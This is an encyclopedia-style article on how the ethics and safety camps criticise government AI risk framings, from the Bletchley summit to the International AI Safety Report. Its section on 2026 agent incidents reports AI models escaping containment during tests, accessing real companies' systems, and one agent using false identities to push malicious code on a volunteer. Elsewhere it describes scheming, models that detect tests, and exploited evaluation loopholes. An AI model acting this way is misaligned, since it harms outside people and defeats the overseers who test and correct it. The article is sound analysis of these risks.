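# Criticism of government AI risk framings from the AI ethics and AI safety camps

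## How governments have described AI risk since 2023

Governments have published joint descriptions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. These descriptions now appear in summit declarations, in a recurring scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and in the founding papers of state bodies that test advanced AI models. Critics from AI ethics hold that the Bletchley texts exaggerated speculative catastrophes and neglected harms AI was already causing, while advocates of AI safety hold that later texts dropped the danger of people losing control of AI systems.

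Both objections concern risk framing, meaning which dangers an official text names, in what order, with what causes and with whom responsible. Framing matters because officials use it to divide up work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four early priorities for the new testing body. Its staff were to check whether models could help malicious actors, how models affected society (including through biased outputs and privacy harms), how well safeguards held, and whether models had abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves. Testers were not required to examine harms outside those four areas, at least at first. The institute's possible research projects followed similar lines, ranging from techniques for finding bias in training data to better ways of measuring what a model can do.

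The way governments describe AI risk also affects the rules they write. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report to the government, and it set a lower computing-power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for any other kind. Michael Frank points this out in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The threshold was lower because the order's drafters saw biological weapons as a special danger.

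### The two camps

"AI ethics camp" is a loose label for researchers, unions and rights groups who prioritise discrimination, surveillance, labour and concentrated power. They base their arguments largely on documented harms. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists some of the best-known cases: racial bias in facial recognition, in software that predicts reoffending, and in healthcare tools that underestimate the needs of patients from marginalised ethnic groups. Researchers gather at the annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency and work at bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. Trade unions and civil-rights organisations provide much of the camp's political influence. Authors and artists often take the same side, and according to CSIS, they almost universally call the apparent inclusion of their works in training data "theft".

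People in the AI safety camp, an equally loose grouping, prioritise catastrophic misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. They fear, for instance, that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or that a highly capable system could pursue a goal its developers never intended and resist correction. They argue that the harm would be severe and that, if the danger is real, the technical work to avert it has to start before the evidence is conclusive. Typical institutions are the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and safety teams at AI companies. In 2023, several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

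Many people belong to both camps or to neither. Deborah Raji, known for audits of facial recognition, helped write the 2025 report, and Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, advised on it. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has criticized both faulty predictive software and confident forecasts of catastrophe, was also an adviser. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reviewed drafts.

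### The Bletchley agenda and the discussion paper

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guidance page, set out the summit's scope. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". An industry body that four AI companies launched in July 2023 had reserved the term for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out of governance altogether, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The UK definition included the leading existing models, but the summit's scope still mostly excluded less advanced systems, apart from a few single-purpose ("narrow") ones with dangerous capabilities.

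Within that field, the government chose two risks. The first was misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour might depart from human values and intentions. The same page defines AI safety far more broadly, covering deliberate and accidental harms to individuals and nations, whether physical, psychological or economic. Officials justified the narrower focus by saying that misinformation, bias and mass automation were better left to work already under way at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and to each country's domestic policy. The strength of that justification depends on whether the other forums addressed those risks.

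A week before the summit, the UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that took a wider view. Two companion reports came with it, one of which drew on intelligence assessments, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The discussion paper covers individual risks under the headings of societal harms, misuse and loss of control, in that order. The societal harms include a degraded information environment, labour market disruption and bias. Market concentration appears earlier, among "cross-cutting" conditions that could make many other risks worse, where the government warned of less consumer choice, more surveillance and an erosion of democratic norms.

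The paper is heavily hedged on loss of control. The government called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and recorded the view of some experts that attention to it distracts from present harms. The paper's reviewers held very different opinions. They included Bengio, Narayanan and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. According to the introduction, the overarching danger is that the public would lose trust in AI and so forgo its benefits. The paper was not binding, since the government described it as a discussion paper and not a policy position. Still, it was broader than the agenda, so any assessment of what the UK said about AI risk in autumn 2023 has to consider both.

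Delegates at the summit went beyond its agenda. They discussed misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, loss of control and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. According to CSIS, the last of these topics caused the sharpest contention during and after the event. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers conceded that participants had differed over which risks should come first, but added that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the countries present backed a "State of the Science" report chaired by Bengio.

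### Three categories of risk

The International AI Safety Report is the most detailed official description of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio led 75 experts on the interim version of May 2024, 96 on the first full edition of January 2025, and more than 100 on the second edition of February 2026. Governments commissioned the report, publish it, and nominate an advisory panel, but the writers control the content and recommend no policies. The report is unusual among official framings because no minister negotiated its wording.

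Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, introduced a classification that both later editions keep. *Malicious use* is harm that people do deliberately with AI. *Malfunction* is harm from AI that does not behave as intended, even though nobody using it means any harm; the scholarly response *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) sums the category up as "unintended harm". *Systemic risk* is harm from the wide deployment of AI across society. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for the large-scale dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models.) The headings under each category have changed a good deal:

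| Category | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; disinformation; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content; manipulation of opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
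| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The major change came when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They justify the narrower scope much as the UK justified its summit agenda. They cite the Bletchley Declaration's remark that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, and they leave broader concerns to other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. They also argue that policymakers most need a careful synthesis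 of the evidence where scientific understanding is thinnest.

### Four cases in the classification

In the first example, an employer ranks job applications with a language model. If the model marks down qualified candidates because of their names, the harm is classed as a malfunction, under bias. Bengio cites studies in which models screening CVs often favoured White female names over Black female names, though in some tests Hispanic or Black men fared worst. He calls the evidence on the combined effects of race and gender early and inconclusive. In the interim report, Bengio set aside the risks of narrow AI, giving biased hiring decisions as an example of the harm it can do. The report therefore covered a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model but not an older, single-purpose tool, even if a rejected applicant could never tell the two apart. Neither kind of tool has had a section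 since 2026.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are easy to classify because someone intends the harm, and all three editions count them as malicious use. In May 2024 Bengio found no substantial sign that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using such systems. Texts that name the same danger can still differ over who is responsible for it. The UK had framed misuse at Bletchley around non-state actors, whereas Bengio and colleagues also included state-associated attackers. CSIS contrasts the UK's framing with the debate in Washington, where many saw China as a main cyber threat.

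If an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, switched off the log its operators use to watch it, the case would fall under loss of control, which is classed as a malfunction. Bengio calls the ability to reach goals by evading oversight "scheming", and reports that outside testers found the basic capabilities for simple forms of it in o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so one evasive act does not amount to it. A system would need capabilities strong enough to defeat human countermeasures, and it would have to use them. It might do so because its training had given it a goal that nobody intended, or because a person had told it to. The second case fits the classification badly, because a person who deliberately sets an AI system loose is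 doing harm on purpose, yet the 2025 edition discusses it under malfunctions.

The definition of loss of control changed slightly between editions. In 2025 Bengio described "hypothetical future scenarios"; the 2026 executive summary refers only to "scenarios". Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

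The fourth case is market concentration, which the 2024 and 2025 editions listed as a systemic risk. A handful of companies dominate general-purpose AI. Bengio warns that if banks and hospitals all depend on the same few systems, one bug could cause failures across whole sectors at once. This is mainly an engineering concern about single points of failure. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper, which warned about surveillance and democratic norms, had come closer to what the ethics camp means by concentrated power. The 2026 edition has no separate section on market concentration.

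These cases show that the classification sorts harms by whether they arise from a user's intent, a system's behaviour, or the scale of deployment. It has no category for harm that follows from a company's deliberate business decision. Copyright is the clearest example. Developers choose which works to train on, and many authors regard that choice as a wrong for which the developers are responsible, but the 2024 and 2025 editions class copyright as a systemic risk, alongside effects that no single actor chose.

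The classification lists the two camps' leading worries, bias and loss of control, together under malfunction, so it does not itself set the camps against each other. The grouping is reasonable because in both cases a system does something its developers did not intend. In 2023 the UK government had already described discrimination by a model as "a kind of alignment problem", using the safety camp's word for making AI systems do what people intend. It concluded that both alignment and AI ethics deserved investment.

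The International AI Safety Report also leaves open whether bias or loss of control should come first. The 2025 edition, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, listed biased outputs among the well-established harms. It placed loss of control among the risks for which evidence was only gradually emerging and on which experts disagreed sharply. Bias comes first if risks are ranked by the strength of the evidence, and loss of control if they are ranked by the worst possible outcome. In the 2026 edition, only loss of control still has its own section. The editors' reason is that they focus on the risks that are least understood. That is a respectable reason, but it means that good documentation of a harm now counts against its inclusion.

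### Summits and institutes by date

- **1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park.** Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK launches its AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2024, Seoul.** South Korea co-hosts the second summit, which receives Bengio's interim report.
- **February 2025, Paris.** France hosts the AI Action Summit. The United States does not join the closing statement, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes.
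- **February and June 2025, London and Washington.** The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute, and later its American counterpart becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **February 2026, New Delhi.** India opens the AI Impact Summit to some 300,000 people. The United States, China and the European Union all endorse the Delhi Declaration, which centres on adoption and development.
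- **21–22 June 2027, Geneva (planned).** Switzerland will host the fifth summit under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports.

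## The charge that Bletchley inflated speculative risk

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter complaining that it was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The charge of inflation is that officials gave conjectures about future AI more weight than the evidence supported.

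### The letters, the briefing and the editorial

Three groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress, a federation of 48 British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The campaign's own announcement, Adam Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, names signatories including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, and American, European and international union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* adds Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council.

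The signatories objected to the guest list as well as the subject. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, while companies that build frontier systems helped to shape the rules. The harms they named were workers being fired by an algorithm, loan applicants being profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing that researchers have discredited. They did not dismiss future risks altogether, but argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

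A second letter came from people inside the summit. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributes it to 11 organisations, but the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit and signatory, lists seven organisations and five individuals. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws and add new ones on independent testing, legal liability and redress. They never used the word "speculative", and they wanted regulation to cover "the full range of risks". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which belongs to the safety camp, was able to sign.

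Descriptions of this second letter made it sound harsher than it was. Scientific American's reporter wrote that the signatories had accused the summit of doing the world a disservice, and gave the "science-fictional idea" of a sentient AI enslaving humanity as one example of the summit's concerns, though the signatories had written nothing of the kind. One signatory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, introduced the letter on its website, in *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), as a call to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models", a sharper contrast than the letter contains.

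Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing published that October, had described the agenda as mainly about technical methods for avoiding "hypothetical 'extreme risks'". Its researchers distinguished well-evidenced harms, such as the tendency of some systems to reproduce bias, from harms that are hard or impossible to prove because they would come from technologies that do not yet exist. They put existential risk in the second group, along with mass unemployment from automation, a leading worry of the unions that had signed the open letter. They still thought that all these harms could reasonably count as AI safety.

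Much of the vocabulary predated the summit. In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned of "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and called AI's present risks "real and here now". In June the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes them as calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering". By the eve of the summit, Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) had asked the UK not to be led by "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'".

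### What makes a risk speculative

The critics used "speculative" as a rebuke, but the word can also be neutral. A claim about future harm is speculative when it depends on a chain of steps that nobody has observed, usually because the systems involved do not exist yet. People support such claims mainly by reasoning, which may be good, and the claims may turn out to be true.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with this one. A risk is uncertain when the evidence about it does not settle how likely or how bad it is. Bias in AI hiring tools is an example, since researchers have observed it but do not yet know its full pattern. A risk is improbable when its chance is low, and people may know that chance very well. For example, Price estimates from counts of flights and crashes that about one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident.

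Engineers may understand exactly how a harm would happen even if it has never happened before. Before January 1986, NASA had never lost a space shuttle. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, nevertheless warned that cold weather could make the seals fail and kill the crew. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch. The danger was unprecedented but hardly speculative, since the engineers were reasoning about a part they knew.

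Speculation also comes in degrees. In June 2023 *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential*, an article by AI researchers in The Conversation, described AI that surpasses people at every task as "an even more speculative concept" than AI with general human-level ability. Of the dangers on the Bletchley agenda, AI-assisted cyberattacks required only one new element, the AI assistance, since the attackers and their targets already existed. Loss of control required models with abilities that no one had yet seen, a reason for those models to act against their operators' wishes, and operators who could not stop them.

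### The argument in four steps

Most of the criticism fits one argument:

1. The harms that Bletchley put first lack evidence.
2. The present harms of AI are well documented.
3. Policy should follow evidence.
4. So the summit's priorities were wrong.

In autumn 2023 the first premise was largely right about loss of control. The UK government called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical in its own discussion paper, and Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He defended the focus by saying that the consequences would be very serious if the risk materialised. The premise was weaker on misuse, which took up half the agenda and which the open letter included under "existential risks".

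Governments were also more careful in the text they signed than some ministers were in their speeches, so the charge of inflation has more support in the speeches. The Bletchley Declaration contains the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not the word "existential". Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, used that word in her opening remarks, when she compared AI to the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer and called for a similar effort to "effectively tackle an existential problem". Daniel Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, quotes her as evidence that the UK had embraced the idea of existential risk.

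The second premise is the strongest of the three. The attendees who signed the communique pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses, damage to competition and harm to the information people rely on. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that British authorities were already using or testing AI in benefit decisions, Home Office risk assessments and police facial recognition. Ministers did not dispute any of this. The evidence shows that these harms occur but not how often, and neither group of signatories gave totals. Ranking present harms against future ones requires some idea of their scale.

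### Price's reply on vast but unlikely harms

Price replied to the third premise. He first made the case in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, July 2023), a response to the *Nature* editorial, and later developed it alone. He argues that the worse a potential failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency staff already work this way, treating many patients for heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is far worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts instead accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is the graver error.

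Price does not put the principle in symbols, but a rule of expected loss makes it more exact. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the fraction of the risk that an investigation would remove, and *c* the cost of the investigation. An investigation is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. If *H* is the death of all eight billion people alive, even a one in ten million chance means an expected loss of 800 lives. Price takes that chance, the accident rate of commercial flights, as a very crude upper limit on the danger people should accept from AI.

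Price answers two objections. One is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe as they might measure an engine's failure rate. He replies that decision makers often have to work with rough expert judgements, as they did with *Challenger*. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. No large trial could have shown who was right before the launch.

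The other objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price accepts the point in general but denies that it applies here, because the probabilities that AI researchers give are "very far from tiny". This is the weakest part of his case, because those researchers were estimating what critics called speculative, and Price acknowledges that major figures fall on both sides. He also concedes that the *Challenger* engineers had a closer connection to their machine, which they had helped to design, while no one had built the kind of AI that causes most concern.

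A critic can accept all of this and still question *r*. If nobody knows what an uncontrollable system would look like, money spent investigating it may remove almost none of the risk, however large *H* is. That doubt was reasonable in 2023 but grew weaker after the findings on scheming in o1. The cost was also modest. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that the government had committed £100 million over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, had an annual budget of about £154 million. The institute made the comparison to show how little the UK was spending on AI governance as a whole.

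Price's principle rebuts the demand that people stop talking about catastrophe, but it does not show that catastrophe should come first on the agenda of a two-day summit, and he did not argue that it should. He wanted one community to deal with near and distant risks together, and called the split between them "a wholly unnecessary distraction". The British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* took the same position for the UK's national academies, calling for systems that address both immediate effects and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

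### Evidence for laws and evidence for research

The critics themselves did not apply the third premise strictly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing cited medicines as a model. A drug company must produce evidence of safety before selling a product, and regulators do not wait for patients to fall ill. The institute rejected the claim that AI is too new and complex to regulate yet. The attendees' letter likewise called for mandatory independent testing at every stage of development. Under such rules, a developer would have to show that a frontier model stays within its limits before releasing it, even if no earlier model had exceeded them.

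A better version of the premise separates regulation from research. Legal duties and penalties need evidence that a harm is real, or at least that a product is of a dangerous type, while research is most useful where evidence is thin. By that standard, it was sensible for the summit to back a scientific report and for the UK to launch a testing institute, since both were ways of finding out more.

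The government is harder to defend on legal duties. In the same October speech, Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how it could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". That may be a fair question about frontier models, but it is a poor excuse for inaction on automated dismissal or predictive policing, which researchers had studied for years. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group made this criticism, saying that the focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" was hard to reconcile with the government's own use of AI, which was exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Some critics went further and made a separate causal claim, that talk of catastrophe had drawn attention away from such harms.

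### Where the Declaration put its weight

A paragraph in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) counts against the criticism that Bletchley ignored present harms. Before they mention frontier AI, the signatory governments list human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention. They call all of these "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They also state that AI poses significant risks in daily life, such as in housing, employment, health and justice.

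The governments commit to more on frontier AI than on fairness and bias. On fairness and bias, they welcome the efforts of others in existing forums and promise general cooperation on the broad range of AI risks. On frontier AI, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, call a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent", and set a joint agenda to build a shared scientific picture of the dangers and develop national policies in light of it. They set no comparable agenda for fairness and rights. The ethics camp was right that governments had undertaken to do much less about its concerns, although it was wrong if it meant that they had failed to name them.

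The governments said frontier risks were urgent because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They saw this lack of knowledge about a fast-moving technology as a reason to hurry, while *Nature*'s editors and the open letter's signatories saw it as a reason to turn to problems that were better understood. Price's argument supports the governments on whether to investigate, but it has no bearing on whether enforcing the law against biased systems and writing new protections for workers deserved an agenda of their own.

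### The same charge in favour of faster adoption

People who wanted less regulation also complained about speculation. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, agreed in part with the open letter. He complained that the United States had equated AI safety with "speculative concerns about existential risks", and wrote that many top researchers firmly reject the doomsday scenarios.

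The trade unions and rights groups went on to demand enforceable rules on companies. Castro feared that governments would stop funding and deploying a useful technology if they believed it might destroy humanity. He wanted the US government to win foreign support for standards it was developing with the private sector, and he hoped that later summits would focus on speeding up innovation and adoption. The shared premise does not favour either programme. They differ because the unions' case depended on the second premise, about documented harms, which had almost no part in Castro's.

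Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, went further, telling Scientific American that she had begun to worry that any focus on risk, even a broad one, was "overly helpful to corporations at the expense of people". Companies had been very willing to sign up to a focus on risk. She wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights. A rights-based approach avoids much of the dispute about probabilities, because a tenant or job applicant treated unlawfully by a system has a claim no matter how rare such cases are. It offers less guidance on dangers that have not yet wronged anyone, which are the ones Price's principle addresses.

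### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had reached real companies or people during cybersecurity tests. Their accounts are the best evidence so far on whether the first premise still holds.

OpenAI states in its technical report that in July its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. The company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs beforehand. The company maintains that guardrails in its public products would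 have identified the activity as unsafe.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of outside organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. Two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, and took full responsibility.

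In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered protected systems at three companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had built the tests around a fictional company whose name, by mistake, matched a real internet domain. Google said the model stopped after identifying the systems as belonging to real companies, and that the incidents did no damage. Google also said it did not consider the behaviour an alignment failure.

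AISI's case involves the most troubling conduct, although its agents did not break out of anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models in July. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it had never before seen such clear autonomy and deception outside a simulation without specific prompting.

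### What the incidents show about control

The four cases do not carry equal weight. Anthropic's and Google's models treated real systems as part of an exercise after people had left a connection open or chosen an unlucky name. Those cases are better evidence of careless testing than of the models' dispositions. OpenAI's models got past barriers that the company had built to contain them. In AISI's tests, an agent deceived people to complete its task, though nobody had told it to deceive them.

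In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether a mistaken belief about being in a simulation could also excuse the AISI agent's behaviour. They re-created the situation in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results, though less prominently. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

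Oversight failed in several places. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and the institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Ritika Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

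The first premise therefore no longer holds in its 2023 form. Testers have observed agents exceeding their authorised limits in the real world, deceiving people and going undetected for a time. None of these incidents meets the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because people regained control each time.

The incidents are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI and AISI both concluded that the agents were trying to finish a test, and neither reported an agent pursuing a lasting aim of its own or defeating a determined effort to shut it down. The incidents have no bearing on whether AI could help a novice make a biological weapon, the other main fear at Bletchley. They also don't establish a probability. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, involved unsanctioned action, but the runs were not independent because later agents picked up material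 that an earlier one had left for them. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means. AISI cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

These accounts come from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and they had reasons to stress that no harm was done. But METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of the OpenAI incident on the same day as the company's report, and AISI intends to have METR review its case too. Journalists used more dramatic language than the companies did. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok", which suggests a frenzy, whereas OpenAI described a model persisting with its assigned problem.

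Evidence from 2026 suggests that investigating a speculative risk can be worthwhile, since AISI, which the UK launched at Bletchley, found and documented one of the clearest cases. But these later findings cannot show that officials had good evidence in 2023. The record is also awkward for supporters of the Bletchley approach, because all four incidents happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, the kind of work that the summit promoted, and AISI's own choices helped make its incident possible.

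Some ethics critics see the incidents as confirming their view. Jason Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, argues that AI leaders keep warning of a future loss of control while their own reports describe a present one. In his view, decades of attention to existential risk encouraged governments to wait for a great disaster and leave smaller, more tractable failures alone. If he is right that control is already failing, the four-step argument supports one of Bletchley's priorities, because loss of control, at least on a small scale, is now among the documented harms that policy should follow. Millar also predicts that today's neglected failures "will almost certainly" end up in whatever AI causes larger disasters. This forecast is about systems nobody has built, so it is speculative in the same sense as the fears he criticises.

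## The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The ethics camp's second complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI is already doing. The agent incidents of 2026 made loss of control less speculative, but they do not settle this complaint, because concern about a real danger can still divert resources. A government that rightly worries about AI-assisted bioweapons may staff that work with people who had been checking benefit systems for bias. Spending on an imaginary danger, meanwhile, may take nothing away from work on present harms, for instance if the money comes from donors who would never have paid for bias audits.

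To prove distraction, a critic has to show that present harms would have received more attention if people had talked less about catastrophe. The neglect of present harms alone does not prove this, because governments neglect problems for many reasons. The charge could also be true even if attention to present harms has grown, since it might otherwise have grown faster.

Talk of catastrophe could displace public concern, media coverage, research money or legislative time. The first three can grow, since people can worry about more things, newspapers can run more stories about AI, and new donors can appear. Legislative time is much harder to add. Talk of catastrophe could therefore distract lawmakers from present harms even if it doesn't distract the public.

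### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the charge from editorials, interviews and blog posts. One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their version runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
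   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

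For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. They accept that AI executives are prominent in the debate and that lobbying for self-regulation can distract. But tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the dangers, so wealth and existing power explain executives' prominence better than talk of existential risk does.

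Swoboda and colleagues' reply on corporate framing is weaker. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. Neither case shows what companies prefer to discuss with ministers, since a firm can apologise for a scandal and still steer policy meetings towards the distant future. They also concede that very abstract talk about future systems could distract if it played down current harms.

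On legislation, they note that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms. They are weaker evidence that catastrophic risks took no time away from those harms, because California's legislature had already debated and passed the bill that Newsom vetoed.

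They argue that the second premise doesn't hold as a general rule, because attention is not always zero-sum. Concern about a very large risk can lead people to examine smaller ones along the way. They admit that there are some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might work to remove prejudice and abuse from training data, while one worried about extinction might expect that work to achieve little.

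Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. This is a fair judgement of the evidence they review, although the charge could still be true. Their reconstruction also omits the simplest argument for distraction, which is that officials can handle only a few AI problems at once, that they took up catastrophe as one of them, and that they would otherwise have taken up a present harm. The first two claims are plausible for the UK in autumn 2023, but the third needs proof.

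### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

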